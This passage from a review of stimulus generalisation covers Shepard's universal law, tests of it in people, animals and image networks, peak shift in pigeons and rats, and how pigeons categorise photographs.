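The program assumes that generalisation decreases with distance, but not that it follows any particular curve. The data can still be used to distinguish between curves. For example, if tones A, B, C and D lie on a line and each neighbouring pair has a value of 0.5, the neighbours must be equally spaced, whatever the curve. An exponential law predicts 0.25 for tones two steps apart and 0.125 for those three steps apart. A bell-shaped curve that also starts at 0.5 predicts 0.06 and 0.002, and a straight line predicts zero for both.

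This check works only if the map has few dimensions. With nearly as many dimensions as stimuli, the program can match almost any order of values, so the distances mean very little. The decline itself is circular, as critics charge, because the method guarantees it, but the shape of the decline in a map with few dimensions is not.

A scale that doesn't come from the responses avoids the problem. Cheng used theoretically derived scales in *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* (2000), which tested how far bees generalise from a rewarded place to other places. The gradients followed Shepard's law for both distance from a landmark and direction to it.

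Research on perception offers another independent scale. For many quantities, the psychological scale is logarithmic because people notice relative rather than absolute changes. Howard and Shankar (2016), in *Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world*, describe evidence that this also holds for number and perhaps time, though not for circular quantities such as orientation. On a logarithmic scale, weights of 50 and 200 grams are equally far from a trained weight of 100 grams. An exponential gradient on that scale would look lopsided on a graph marked in grams, so a lopsided gradient alone is not evidence against the law.

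### Judgements of photographs

Shepard fitted his curve to data on shapes, speech sounds, Morse code signals, and colours as seen by people and pigeons. The stimuli were simple and the sets small, because scaling needs data on many pairs. In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) tested the law on 605,019 human judgements of photographs, using 120 pictures each of animals, fruits and vegetables.

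About a third of the judgements came from an earlier study in which people rated how similar two pictures were. The rest came from 2,406 people who judged generalisation. They learned that the animal in one picture had a made-up enzyme, then rated from 0 to 10 how likely the animal in another picture was to have it too. The fruit and vegetable questions took the same form. Marjieh and colleagues arranged each set of pictures on a four-dimensional map and compared several curves relating the ratings to distance.

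An exponential curve explained 85% of the variation in similarity across pairs of animals, 58% for fruits and 65% for vegetables. A straight line explained 78%, 44% and 51%. A curve free to bend in many places explained at most 1 percentage point more than the exponential, so another smooth curve could add little.

The enzyme ratings are closer to what the law describes, and for them the exponential fitted only slightly better than a straight line. It accounted for 52%, 32% and 20% of the variation, against 50%, 30% and 18% for the line. The difference was small partly because the ratings were noisy. When the researchers split the vegetable ratings randomly in half, the halves correlated at only 0.19. The generalisation data clearly show a decline that gradually levels off, but they are weak evidence that the curve is exponential.

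A quadratic curve fit almost as well as the exponential in every set, and Marjieh and colleagues didn't fit a bell curve. Their exponential had an adjustable floor, which the simplest form of Shepard's law lacks. On a scale where a picture compared with itself scores 1, the fitted floors for the enzyme ratings were 0.15 for animals, 0.28 for fruits and 0.38 for vegetables. People may well think that any two vegetables have a fair chance of sharing an enzyme. If so, the floor reflects what they already know about vegetables, and the ratings might have fallen further if the set had included pictures of tools or cars.

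Evidence for an exponential in people comes from naming as well as from rating scales. In *Unsupervised categorization as similarity-based generalization*, Alvarez asked people to make up names for novel objects. The probability that two objects got the same name fell exponentially with their dissimilarity.

### Bell curves and rising curves

Animal data seem to support the exponential less. *A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviewed experiments on insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including people. It found similar patterns across these groups and the different senses, and for both learned and inherited responses. The shape of the gradient depended mainly on the kind of dimension along which the stimuli varied.

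Ghirlanda and Enquist found that Gaussian (bell-shaped) curves fit better than exponentials on dimensions where the total stimulation stays the same but its arrangement on the sense organs changes, as when a light changes colour. A Gaussian is rounded at the top and falls steeply further out. If a Gaussian and an exponential both reach 0.37 at 10 units, the Gaussian is higher at 5 units (0.78 against 0.61) and far lower at 20 (0.02 against 0.14). Nosofsky (1988) also reports a Gaussian relation in experiments in which people identified and categorised stimuli.

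Smoothly stretching or squeezing the axis bends the sides of an exponential gradient but leaves its peak sharp, so a change of scale can't explain a rounded peak. Few experiments, however, test enough stimuli close to the trained one to show which shape the peak has. The gradients of Guttman and Kalish's pigeons, for instance, could have had either a sharp or a rounded peak between 540 and 560 nanometres.

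Perceptual noise is a better explanation. Rustom, Öğmen and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization*, recount Shepard's point that his derivation applies to a test immediately after a single learning trial. If the test is delayed, or the learner is trained on several similar stimuli, noise in the learner's internal representation can turn the exponential into a Gaussian.

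Noise in perception can round the top of an exponential curve, but it barely changes how quickly the curve falls at larger distances. Suppose that responding follows the exponential with μ = 0.1 and that the learner's perception of each test stimulus is off by a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 units. The average response is then 0.70 at the trained stimulus, 0.60 at 5 units, 0.41 at 10, 0.15 at 20 and 0.06 at 30. The first 5 units reduce the response by only 14%, instead of 39% without noise. From 20 to 30 units, the response falls to 0.37 of its value at 20, as it would without noise, whereas the Gaussian in the earlier comparison would fall to less than 0.01 of its value at 20.

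This kind of noise therefore explains a rounded top but not a Gaussian tail. Experiments with distant test stimuli could distinguish the two theories, but animals respond so little to these stimuli that a few stray pecks can change the result.

Intensity dimensions, such as loudness or brightness, are a more serious problem for the law. Ghirlanda and Enquist found that gradients on these dimensions often keep rising past the trained stimulus, so animals respond considerably more to some new stimuli than to the trained one. The rats that spent more time near a panel twice as long as the trained one may be a similar case. Shepard's derivation can't produce this, because no stimulus can be more likely to share the consequence than the one that was followed by it. The rise may come from an unlearned tendency to react more to stronger stimuli, added to the learned response, but the law would then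 still describe only part of what the animal does.

### Efficient coding

Chris Sims derived the law differently in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception* (2018). He started from the fact that any perceptual system can transmit only a limited amount of information about a stimulus, so it will sometimes mistake one stimulus for another. A well-designed system should rarely make its most harmful mistakes.

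The mathematics comes from rate-distortion theory, which engineers use to work out how much they can compress a signal for a given loss of quality. Let c be the loss from perceiving stimulus j when the real stimulus is i, with no loss for a correct perception. The best system for a given information limit perceives j with probability proportional to q·exp(−βc), where q is how often it perceives j overall. The number β is larger when the system can transmit more information. If mistaking i for j causes the same loss as mistaking j for i, everything except exp(−βc) cancels in Shepard's square-root formula.

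Generalisation therefore falls exponentially with the penalty for a mistake, and Sims does not need to assume natural kinds or regions. If the penalty is proportional to psychological distance, the result is Shepard's law. If an error twice as large carries four times the penalty, the gradient is a Gaussian. The theory could explain both of the disputed shapes, but only if researchers measure the penalties independently. If they choose whatever penalties fit the gradient, this account becomes circular too. Marjieh and colleagues note that even the richer stimuli Sims considered, such as synthesised instrument sounds and patterns of vibration, came in sets of only about 10 to 20.

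The theory is also about mistakes in telling stimuli apart, but Hovland's volunteers responded strongly even to tones they could easily tell from the trained one. Limited perception can hardly explain this, although limited memory of the trained tone might explain some of it.

### Several examples

Shepard's original law covers a single trained stimulus. In 2001, Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended his reasoning to several stimuli. They added the size principle. Under this principle, if examples come at random from the consequential region, a small region that contains them all is more probable than a large one that also does. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) summarises the theory.

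Suppose a learner considers two regions equally likely to contain all the stimuli that share a consequence. One is 10 units long and lies inside the other, which is 40 units long. A random example has a probability density of 1/10 if it is drawn from the small region and 1/40 if it is drawn from the large one. After one example inside the small region, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of that region, so a new stimulus that is only in the large region has a 0.2 probability of sharing the consequence. Each further example inside the small region multiplies the odds by 4, which lowers this probability to 0.06 after two examples and 0.015 after three. A single example in the large region but outside the small one raises the probability to 1.

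More examples within a narrow range therefore make the gradient steeper, and widely spread examples make it shallower. In many other models, the learner stores each example and adds up exponential curves centred on the examples. Another positive example can only increase responding to other inputs in these models, unless the model also changes how it measures distance. The size principle might also explain why Hearst and Koresko's pigeons had steeper gradients after more sessions with a vertical line, if each session counted as further evidence that only vertical lines brought food.

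The result depends on how the learner thinks the examples were chosen. If it picked berries without regard to kind and then found out which were poisonous, it cannot judge the size of the region from how close together the poisonous ones are. In the two-region example, the probability would stay at 0.5 however many examples fell inside the small region. Two learners with identical training could therefore generalise differently if they made different assumptions about how the examples were chosen.

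Peterson and Griffiths tested the size principle indirectly, using similarity ratings. If the principle holds, sharing a rare feature should add more to the similarity of two objects than sharing a common one. For example, an attraction to shiny objects should add more to the similarity of two birds than having wings. Peterson and Griffiths estimated how much each shared feature contributed to people's ratings and compared this with the number of objects that had the feature.

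The relation went in the predicted direction in 36 of 37 datasets. In five sets of photographs, where the features came from a neural network, the average correlation was about −0.42. It was −0.43 in 15 categories of words and −0.63 in 17 smaller word datasets. The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of those datasets had very few usable features. For example, the correlation of −1.00 for fish was based on only two features, and a straight line always fits two points perfectly.

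These results support the idea that people give more weight to rare features, but nobody in these studies generalised from several examples. Peterson and Griffiths also cite an argument by Navarro and Perfors that the same relation can arise without assuming random sampling. The tests are therefore only modest evidence for Tenenbaum and Griffiths's explanation.

### Gradients in image networks

Some early networks produced exponential gradients because their designers had built in something like Shepard's regions. Shepard and Kannappan's network had 20 input units, one for each stimulus along a line, and further layers of units that responded to wider and wider ranges of inputs. They weakened the connections by a constant fraction with each wider layer. After training on the tenth stimulus, the response fell exponentially on both sides of it. Gluck also got an approximately exponential gradient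 in *Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning* (1991), using assumptions equivalent to a special case of Shepard's theory. These networks show that simple learning rules can carry out Shepard's calculation, but not that a network would arrive at it without these built-in assumptions.

Rustom and colleagues looked for the gradient in AlexNet, an image classifier not designed around the law. They trained versions of it on 3,019 pictures of animals, many of them camouflaged, in 15 categories, holding back 30% of the pictures for testing. They reduced the activations of the 15 final units for each test picture to a three-dimensional map. They then plotted the activation of the unit for the correct animal against the picture's distance from the centre of that animal's cluster.

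Some activations fell with distance and others rose, so the points didn't form a single declining curve. The researchers searched the map for a different centre from which activation only fell, and called it the "true center". Gradients measured from there were roughly straight lines. In the version trained only on clear pictures, a straight line accounted for 89% to 96% of the variation in activation for clear pictures of three animals. Camouflaged pictures tended to lie near the lower end of the same line, although this version had never been trained on any.

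Rustom and colleagues chose the centre to produce a decline, so the decline is not evidence for the law. The straightness of the line may also come partly from their method, because the activation on the vertical axis was one of the 15 they used to calculate distance. A centre placed where that activation is highest would therefore tend to give a straight line.

A linear decline in these activations doesn't necessarily contradict an exponential law either. AlexNet turns its final activations into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If one activation falls linearly while the others stay the same, the odds of that label fall exponentially. A more informative test would train a network on one stimulus, measure its response probabilities along a graded series, and calculate distance from activations that don't include the response.

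### Predictions for distant inputs

The theories generally predict that a learned response weakens as inputs get further from the trained one, but their predictions of how much remains at a great distance differ enormously. At 100 units, about 1 part in 20,000 of the response remains under the exponential with μ = 0.1. Practically nothing remains under the Gaussian that matches it at 10 units, while 5% remains if very long regions are assumed to be fairly common. If the floors in the enzyme ratings continued indefinitely, between 15% and 38% would remain. Data from stimuli near the trained one can't show which prediction is right, because curves that nearly coincide there can differ by orders of magnitude further out.

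It is also hard to say in advance which inputs are distant. Shepard's derivation takes the psychological space as given, but tones that seem far apart to a person were all close together for Jenkins and Harrison's tone-only pigeons. Training can change the space. Shepard and Kannappan taught their network ten responses in turn, all with the same boundaries between rewarded and unrewarded stimuli. When they trained a new response on a single stimulus, its gradient fell more sharply at the old boundaries.

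For some tasks, distance along the obvious scale is the wrong measure. Tenenbaum and Griffiths imagine a computer that has picked a mathematical property, such as being even, and gives 60 as an example. The number 50 is then more likely than 51 to have the property, although 51 is closer to 60. Their theory can handle this by using sets such as the even numbers or the multiples of ten instead of stretches of a line. But the modeller has to specify which sets the learner considers and how probable each one is initially, and those choices largely determine the theory's predictions for numbers far from 60.

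Shepard's law also covers only the strength of the trained response, not what the learner does instead. A pigeon can walk away from the key, but AlexNet has to divide a total probability of 1 among its labels for every picture, however strange. When one label loses probability, others must gain it, and Shepard's derivation gives no way to work out which ones.

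## Training on two stimuli and testing beyond them

An animal trained on one rewarded stimulus usually responds most to that stimulus or to something very close to it. Adding an S−, a second stimulus that never brings food, to the training can move the peak of the response gradient to a stimulus the animal has never encountered.

### Hanson's pigeons

Harley Hanson demonstrated this in the late 1950s, using Guttman and Kalish's method. All his pigeons earned food by pecking at a key lit at 550 nanometres. A control group had no other training. The other birds sometimes saw the key lit at a longer wavelength, the S−, at which pecking never earned food. The S− was 555, 560, 570 or 590 nanometres, depending on the group. Hanson then stopped the food and tested every bird on a series of wavelengths.

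The control birds pecked most at 550. Livesey and McLaren (2009) recount in *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension* that birds with an S− of 560 strongly preferred 540 to 550, and that their pecking fell off sharply from 530 downwards. The closer the S− was to 550, the further the peak moved in the other direction. Training with an S− therefore made these pigeons respond most to a light for which they had never been rewarded.

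The shifted peaks were also higher than the control group's peak, meaning that Hanson's birds pecked at their new favourite colour more than the control birds pecked at any colour. This happened even though avoiding 560 might be expected to make a bird more cautious about all similar colours.

Weinberg (1973) trained rats to earn food during a sound of 14 clicks per second, with an S− of 18, 36 or 72 clicks per second, or silence. Again, the peak moved further when the two click rates were closer together.

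Peak shift can also disappear. *Stimulus Control in Pigeons After Extended Discriminative Training*, by Yarczower and Curto, reports that Terrace found the shift after 15 sessions of discrimination training in one experiment, but a symmetrical, unshifted gradient after 60 sessions in another. The effect may therefore occur only at an earlier stage of learning. Placing an S− on each side of the S+ should also prevent it, since the two would push the peak in opposite directions. *When time matters* cites an experiment by Ng and colleagues that used this arrangement with people and found no shift.

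### Subtracting one curve from another

Kenneth Spence published a theory in 1937 that predicts peak shift, which Hanson found twenty years later. Collins sets out the theory's assumptions in *Generalization and Decision Theory*. Reward builds a tendency to respond, called excitation, which is strongest at the S+ and spreads to similar stimuli. Responding without reward builds an opposing tendency, called inhibition, which is strongest at the S− and spreads in the same way. The animal's response to any stimulus depends on the excitation at that stimulus minus the inhibition there.

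Suppose that excitation has a height of 100 at 550 nanometres, inhibition has a height of 60 at 560, and both are Gaussian curves with a standard deviation of 20. The net tendency to respond at wavelength x is then

100·exp(−(x − 550)²/800) − 60·exp(−(x − 560)²/800).

This gives 28 at 560, 47 at 550 and 52 at 540, with a peak near 542. Moving from 550 to 540 lowers excitation by 12 points but inhibition by 17, so the bird responds more at 540. By 530, excitation has fallen much further and the net value is only 41.

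The shift depends on the rounded top of the Gaussian, where excitation falls slowly at first. With the exponential curves of Shepard's law, excitation falls fastest right next to the S+. If the two exponentials have equal widths, excitation, inhibition and the difference between them all shrink by the same fraction with each step away from 550 on the side opposite the S−, so the peak stays at 550. An exponential version can produce a shift only if the inhibition curve is narrower than the excitation curve, or if the peak is rounded off, for example by perceptual noise. A Gaussian is a reasonable assumption in at least some cases. In *Spatial peak shift and generalization in pigeons*, Cheng, Spetch and Johnston rewarded birds for responding to a square at one place on a screen, and the gradient across other places was roughly Gaussian.

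To explain Hanson's finding that a closer S− moves the peak further, we must also assume that a bird needs more inhibition to stop pecking at a colour that looks almost like the rewarded one. If inhibition always had a height of 60, an S− at 555 would put the peak at 544, a slightly smaller shift than an S− at 560 produces. The table therefore keeps the excitation curve as before and makes inhibition just strong enough to cancel all responding at the S−.

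| S− (nanometres) | Location of the peak | Height of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 555 | 534 | 17 |
| 560 | 537 | 35 |
| 570 | 543 | 70 |
| 590 | 549 | 98 |

The predicted peaks are now in the right order, but their heights are badly wrong. Subtraction can only lower a curve, so Spence's theory predicts that every discrimination group will respond less than the control group at every wavelength. In this example, it predicts that the birds with the largest shift will hardly peck at all.

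Other evidence on the theory is mixed. Collins describes a 1963 experiment in which Honig and colleagues trained pigeons with a plain white key as the S+ and a black line on the key as the S−. The pigeons responded least when the line was at its trained angle and more the further it was tilted from that angle, which is the upside-down gradient Spence had assumed around an S−. Hearst then measured excitation and inhibition gradients and tried to predict the combined gradient from them. The results generally supported the theory, but responding was most depressed at the S+, whereas Spence's theory puts the greatest inhibition at the S−.

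Part of the increase that subtraction can't explain is called behavioural contrast, in which an animal responds faster to one stimulus after another stops bringing food. Collins examined this increase, along with peak shift, by timing the gaps between pigeons' pecks. Peak shift occurred when a neighbouring colour produced the birds' usual S+ pecking pattern more of the time than the S+ did. The momentary rate of pecking hardly changed, as with the ordinary gradients described earlier. Behavioural contrast also seemed to come from the birds spending more time in their usual pattern, though Collins calls that evidence somewhat equivocal.

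### Overlap in the sense organs

Spence had to assume the shapes of his two curves. In *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* (1999), Ghirlanda and Enquist tried to derive them from how stimuli act on the senses. They represented each stimulus as a list of numbers, one for each receptor cell, with 0 for no activation and 1 for full. To calculate the overlap of two stimuli a and b, written a·b, they multiplied each cell's activation by a by its activation by b, then added the products.

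Overlap differs from similarity because a more intense stimulus can overlap with the trained one more than the trained one overlaps with itself. For example, if a trained stimulus activates both receptors of a two-receptor sense organ at 0.5, its overlap with itself is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. A stronger stimulus that activates both at 0.7 overlaps with the trained one by 0.7, and a weaker one at 0.3 overlaps by 0.3. These two are equally distant from the trained stimulus, so a theory based only on distance would predict equal responses to them.

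After training with an S+ and an S−, Ghirlanda and Enquist rank any test stimulus s by

d(s) = s·s+ − s·s−.

A larger d means a stronger response. On a dimension such as loudness, this ranking has no peak. Each step from the S− towards the S+ changes every receptor's activation by a fixed amount, and further steps in the same direction go beyond the S+. If x is the position on this line, with 0 at the S− and 1 at the S+, the formula becomes

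d = x·‖s+ − s−‖² + a constant,

where ‖s+ − s−‖² is the squared distance between the two trained stimuli. That number is always positive, so d keeps rising until the receptors reach their limits. For example, suppose one receptor is active at 0.6 for the S+ and 0.4 for the S−, and nothing else differs. Then d is 0.2 times the receptor's activation plus a constant, and a stimulus that activates it at 0.9 gets a stronger response than the S+.

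Colour works differently because each receptor in the eye has a wavelength it responds to most. Changing the wavelength makes some receptors less active and others more active, while the total stays roughly the same. A light far from both trained colours activates mostly other receptors, so it overlaps little with either the S+ or the S−, and the response is weak. The gradient therefore has a peak, and an S− nearby shifts it. For colour, the model works much like Spence's, because the overlap between two bell-shaped patterns of activation follows a bell curve as they move apart.

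Both models also predict that pecking will be lowest somewhere beyond the S−, on the side away from the S+. This is hard to see in ordinary experiments, because pecking near the S− is already close to zero. In 1965, Guttman first raised pigeons' responding across the whole range by rewarding them at 19 wavelengths from 510 to 600 nanometres. He then trained them with an S+ at 550 and an S− at 560. The birds pecked least at a wavelength clearly longer than 560.

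The overlap model has less of an advantage when responses to both trained stimuli are rewarded with food. Kalish and Guttman found that pigeons trained at two wavelengths 30 nanometres apart had a gradient with two peaks, while those trained at wavelengths 10 nanometres apart had a single peak in the middle. Responding there was only slightly higher, although simply adding two curves would nearly double it. Ghirlanda and Enquist say their model predicts this modest increase, because the response in the middle should be only mildly stronger than at the trained wavelengths. But adding Gaussian curves also predicts a mildly stronger response in the middle. If two curves 10 nanometres apart each have a peak of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 nanometres, their sum is 194 in the middle and 188 at each trained wavelength.

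The model also does not settle the question of Hanson's raised peak, because d ranks the stimuli without giving response rates. Its clearest new prediction is about two lamps whose total brightness stays the same. If the S+ has the left lamp at 4 units and the right at 6, and the S− has the reverse, an animal should respond even more strongly to a left lamp at 2 and a right lamp at 8 than to the S+. Ghirlanda and Enquist proposed this experiment but did not run it.

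### Louder noises and exaggerated eggs

In 1975, Huff, Sherman and Cohn tested rats with noises of different loudness. One group earned food for responding to a noise of 87 decibels but not to one of 78, and the other group had the opposite training. Both groups responded more to the rewarded noise than to the unrewarded one. Responding kept rising as noises got louder than 87 decibels for the first group, and as they got quieter than 78 for the second.

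The rats in the second group responded most to faint noises, which an unlearned tendency to react more to strong stimuli can't explain. The direction of the rise came from the training. Ghirlanda and Enquist add that some experiments have found gradients that rise and then fall, perhaps because the animals' earlier experience also affects how they respond.

Duration also has a clear "more" and "less". Spetch and Cheng (1998), in *A Step-Function in Pigeons Temporal Generalization in the Peak Shift Task*, trained pigeons to peck after a 2.52-second signal but not after a 5.67-second signal, or the reverse. As the title indicates, the gradient was a step rather than a peak.

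Ethologists, who study animals' natural behaviour, had found similar preferences in the wild long before. They call a stimulus supernormal if an animal responds to it more strongly than to the natural object it resembles. Baerends and Drent placed pairs of grey dummy eggs on the rims of herring gulls' nests. The gulls consistently preferred the lighter dummy unless it was white. In a 1942 study by Tinbergen, male grayling butterflies chased dark dummy females more often than light ones.

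Ringed plovers, whose eggs have dark brown speckles on a light brown background, preferred dummies with black speckles on white. Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest that the egg acts as the S+ and the brownish sand or gravel around it as the S−. A white egg with black speckles would then differ from the sand in the same way as the real egg, but more strongly, like a louder noise for the rats rewarded at 87 decibels. If so, plovers should also prefer a plain sand-coloured egg to a dark one with light speckles. Koehler and Zagarus, who ran the original experiment in 1937, did not try other dummies, so this prediction remains untested.

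Nobody trained the animals in any of these examples, so the S− is a guess. Zebra finches provide better evidence because a young male learns from his parents what each sex looks like, so both the S+ (his mother) and the S− (his father) are known. In a study by Vos, males preferred females whose beak colour differed from their mother's in the direction away from their father's.

### Peak shift in simple networks

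A very small neural network also shows peak shift. It has a row of input units, each most active at a particular wavelength, connected by adjustable weights to one output, which represents the strength of the response. After each trial, a learning rule changes each weight in proportion to its input's activation and to the error, the difference between the correct value and the output.

Every trial with the S+ therefore adds some multiple of the S+ activations to the weights, and every trial with the S− does the same with its own activations, usually with a minus sign. If the weights start at zero, the trained network's response to a test stimulus s must have the form

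a(s·s+) − b(s·s−),

where a and b are numbers that depend on the training. This is the overlap formula again, except that the network has learned how much weight to give each term. Lee and Livesey (2018), in *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, explain the result in terms of the individual units. Those that respond about equally to both stimuli end up with weak connections, because reward strengthens them and non-reward weakens them again. The strongest connections belong to units that respond much more to the S+ than to the S−, and a stimulus slightly beyond the S+ activates more of these.

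The error correction can also explain why Hanson's peaks were high. Suppose the correct output is 100 at 550 nanometres and 0 at 560, and that overlap falls with distance along the same Gaussian as before. In the version of Spence's theory in the table, inhibition from 560 leaves a response of only 22 at 550. In the network, this would be a large error, and training would keep strengthening the connections until the response at 550 was back to 100. That multiplies the whole curve by about 4.5, so the peak at 537 rises from 35 to 160, compared with a peak of 100 for a network trained only on 550.

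With an S− at 555 nanometres, the same calculation gives a peak of 277, which seems too high for a pigeon that may already be pecking fast. The curve is also too wide. With an S− at 560, it falls only from 157 at 540 to 145 at 530, whereas the response rate of Hanson's birds fell sharply at 530. Both results depend on the assumed widths and on the output having no upper limit. But a learner that keeps correcting its response to the S+ is enough to produce a raised peak.

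Blough had used error correction of this kind in a 1975 model of pigeon learning. The model produces realistic gradients with peak shift, but Ghirlanda and Enquist object that its elements don't correspond to anything known in the animal and that it can't explain the results for intensity. Their own networks take receptor activations as inputs. *How training and testing histories affect generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2007) later applied a simple network to errorless learning, in which the trainer introduces the S− so gradually that the animal almost never responds to it. Terrace had found no peak shift in pigeons trained this way. The network reproduced the effects of errorless learning on peak shift and of testing without reward. This is fairly good evidence for the approach, because Ghirlanda and Enquist had developed the network to explain other findings.

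### Choosing the larger one

Spence's theory was originally meant to explain a different finding, called transposition. An animal that has learned to choose a 10-centimetre square over an 8-centimetre one will often choose a new 12.5-centimetre square over the 10-centimetre one, even though choosing the 10-centimetre square has always brought food. The name comes from music, where a melody keeps its pattern when it is moved to a higher key. The obvious explanation is that the animal has learned to choose "the larger one", which is a relation between the squares and not a property of either.

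Spence replied that the animal need not have learned any relation. In the worked example with colours, the net tendency to respond was 52 at 540 nanometres and 47 at 550, the rewarded colour, so a bird that chose the colour with the higher value would pick 540. According to an abstract on the Behaviorist Book Club site, Honig successfully predicted transposition from a generalisation gradient in 1958.

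The two explanations make different predictions for more distant pairs. A bird that had learned to choose the shorter wavelength should pick 530 over 540, then 520 over 530, and so on. In the worked example, the values are 41 at 530 and 24 at 520, so Spence's explanation predicts that the bird would pick the longer wavelength both times. Hanson's results support Spence's explanation here, since his birds' responding declined sharply from 530 downwards. Livesey and McLaren also cite Mackintosh's observation that many laboratory animals show little or no preference for stimuli very different from the S+, even where the relation would make the choice easy.

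Brightness and loudness are a poor choice for this test because the overlap model predicts the same choices that an animal would make if it understood "brighter" or "louder". Under the model, an animal trained to choose the brighter of two lights will keep choosing the brighter one in every new pair, however far that pair is from the training intensities, until its receptors reach their limits.

### People who can state the rule

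People usually behave as if they had learned the relation between the two stimuli. In a typical experiment, volunteers learn to press different keys for two similar stimuli, then sort a wider range without feedback. Livesey and McLaren list studies with brightness, pitch, weight, position and the angle of lines, and in most of them accuracy kept rising towards the ends of the range. For example, someone who has noticed that the left key goes with darker squares will find a nearly black square the easiest to sort.

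Livesey and McLaren tried to get peaked curves by making the difference between the training colours hard to put into words. They trained 32 people on two very similar greens, one slightly yellower and the other slightly bluer. Trials with unrelated patterns separated the green trials, so that nobody could compare the greens directly. By the end of training, accuracy was only about 67%. The test used 15 hues of roughly equal brightness, from greenish yellow to greenish blue.

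In the first third of the test, accuracy was highest for hues three steps beyond the trained ones and fell towards the ends of the range, as it would with peak shift. By the last third, accuracy kept rising to the ends. The volunteers had received no feedback, so they had probably worked out how the two trained hues differed from seeing the full range of colours. They may have worked out which key went with which end by noticing their own choices, for example that they had been pressing the left key for the bluer squares.

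This first experiment was fairly weak evidence. Thirteen of the 32 people had not reached 55% correct in the second half of training, and without them the changes were no longer statistically significant. A second experiment excluded such people from the start, which left 74 participants. After the test, Livesey and McLaren asked them how the training colours had differed. The 42 who could say had rising curves throughout, while the other 32 had peaked curves at first and rising ones later.

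People who noticed the difference had also done better in training, so knowing a rule may not have been the only way they differed from the others. Experiments that change the conditions are more convincing on this point. Jones and McLaren found rising curves with squares of different brightness, but peaked ones when they halved the training or made the feedback less reliable. Most people in those conditions could not identify the rule. Wills and Mackintosh used patterns of abstract shapes, for which a rule is hard to find, and the gradients of people and pigeons had very similar shifted peaks.

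Lee and Livesey interfered with the rule after people had learned it. Their stimuli were sets of nine coloured circles, slightly larger and bluer in one category than in the other. They told each volunteer to attend to either size or colour. The attended feature remained useful on every test trial for one group of volunteers, but on only half the trials for the other group, because on the rest the circles differed only in the other feature. The first group had a rising curve and the second had a shifted peak. An unplanned analysis showed that the second group switched between the two patterns, depending on whether the rule had applied on the previous trial.

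These volunteers had apparently learned both the relation and the particular look of the training stimuli, and the test conditions affected which one they used. Both groups had the same training, so it can't explain the difference. A rising curve alone doesn't prove that a learner has a rule, because Huff and colleagues' rats produced one in response to noise. The case for a rule is stronger with the greens, because brightness hardly varied and the same people's curves changed shape during the test.

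With or without a rule, the strongest or most accurate response in these experiments often went to an input that had never appeared in training. Knowing which input was rewarded is therefore not enough to predict which input will draw the strongest response.

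## Training on many examples and testing new ones

Unlike the colours that Guttman and Kalish used, trees differ in too many ways to be arranged along a single scale. To find out whether a pigeon generalises from some trees to others, experimenters train it on many pictures of trees and then show it pictures it has never seen. They measure the generalisation gap, which is the score on trained pictures minus the score on new ones. If guessing gives 50% correct, a bird that scores 90% on trained pictures and 85% on new ones has learned something that applies well beyond its training pictures. If it scores only 52% on new ones, it has probably just memorised the trained pictures. Experimenters can also enlarge the training set and see whether the gap shrinks.

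### Pigeons and photographs

In 1964, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland gave pigeons food for pecking at colour photographs that contained people, but not at those without people. The birds learned quickly, then correctly sorted photographs they had never seen. *Natural Concepts in Pigeons* (Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable, 1976) extended the experiment to trees, water and one particular woman, photographed from time to time over about a year.

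Each session had 80 slides, about half of which showed the target, such as a tree or water. Pecking at a slide with the target brought food at unpredictable intervals, while pecking at any other slide brought no food and could keep that slide on the screen longer. Many targets were small, distant or off centre. The water ranged from an aerial view of the Atlantic to small puddles, and the slides without water often showed something else shiny, smooth or blue.

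After about 75 sessions, the experimenters ran ten sessions with only new slides. They counted only the pecks before the first food on each slide, so that the birds couldn't use the food to identify the kind of slide. They then calculated the probability that a slide with the target drew faster pecking than one without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.85 for trees and 0.79 for both water and the woman, about the same as in ordinary sessions. Ordinary sessions also included new slides, which could hide a gap between old and new, but most of their slides were probably familiar because the birds had already seen some 6,000 presentations from a pool of 500 to 700 slides.

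Pigeons can learn many other categories. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* lists cubist and impressionist paintings, aerial photographs of natural and man-made structures, and images of benign and malignant breast tissue.

### Could the birds have memorised the pictures?

A pigeon might pass these tests without knowing what trees have in common, by memorising each training slide and pecking at new slides that looked like rewarded ones. One photographer took all of Herrnstein and colleagues' pictures, and the trees came from one part of New England, so new slides probably often resembled old ones.

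The birds' mistakes don't show whether they compared new slides with remembered ones or used a rough rule for trees. Herrnstein and colleagues found that pigeons tended to agree on which new slides were difficult, particularly among slides without the target. The difficulty must therefore have come partly from the slides themselves, but the same picture could fool a bird using either method.

Pictures sorted into two groups at random provide a useful control, because a bird can learn the groups only by memorising the pictures. *Mechanisms of object recognition* describes pigeons that learned "pseudocategories" made of pictures that don't look alike. High scores on the training pictures therefore don't show that a bird has found what the members of a category share.

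The control is more informative when experimenters compare it with a real category. In 1982, Juan Delius and Brigitte Nowak gave pigeons two sets of abstract patterns. The birds learned more easily when one set was entirely symmetrical and the other entirely asymmetrical than when each set contained both kinds. Memorising separate pictures should have been equally hard in both cases, so the birds must have used something that the symmetrical patterns had in common. But symmetrical patterns may look more alike to a pigeon, so the birds could still have memorised some patterns and responded to others that resembled them.

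Pigeons can learn to group pictures that don't look alike if the pictures have had the same consequences. *Mechanisms of object recognition* also describes pigeons that learned to give the same response to two dissimilar categories. When these birds later learned something new about one category, it carried over to the other. A picture the pigeon has never seen has had no consequences yet, so it would still have to resemble some member of the group to be treated as part of it.

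### Symmetrical patterns

Delius studied symmetry again after Huber and colleagues failed to repeat his results. Huber's group had also moved a few squares in symmetrical training patterns, which made some of them asymmetrical. Their pigeons mostly still treated the altered patterns as symmetrical, as if judging them by their likeness to the originals.

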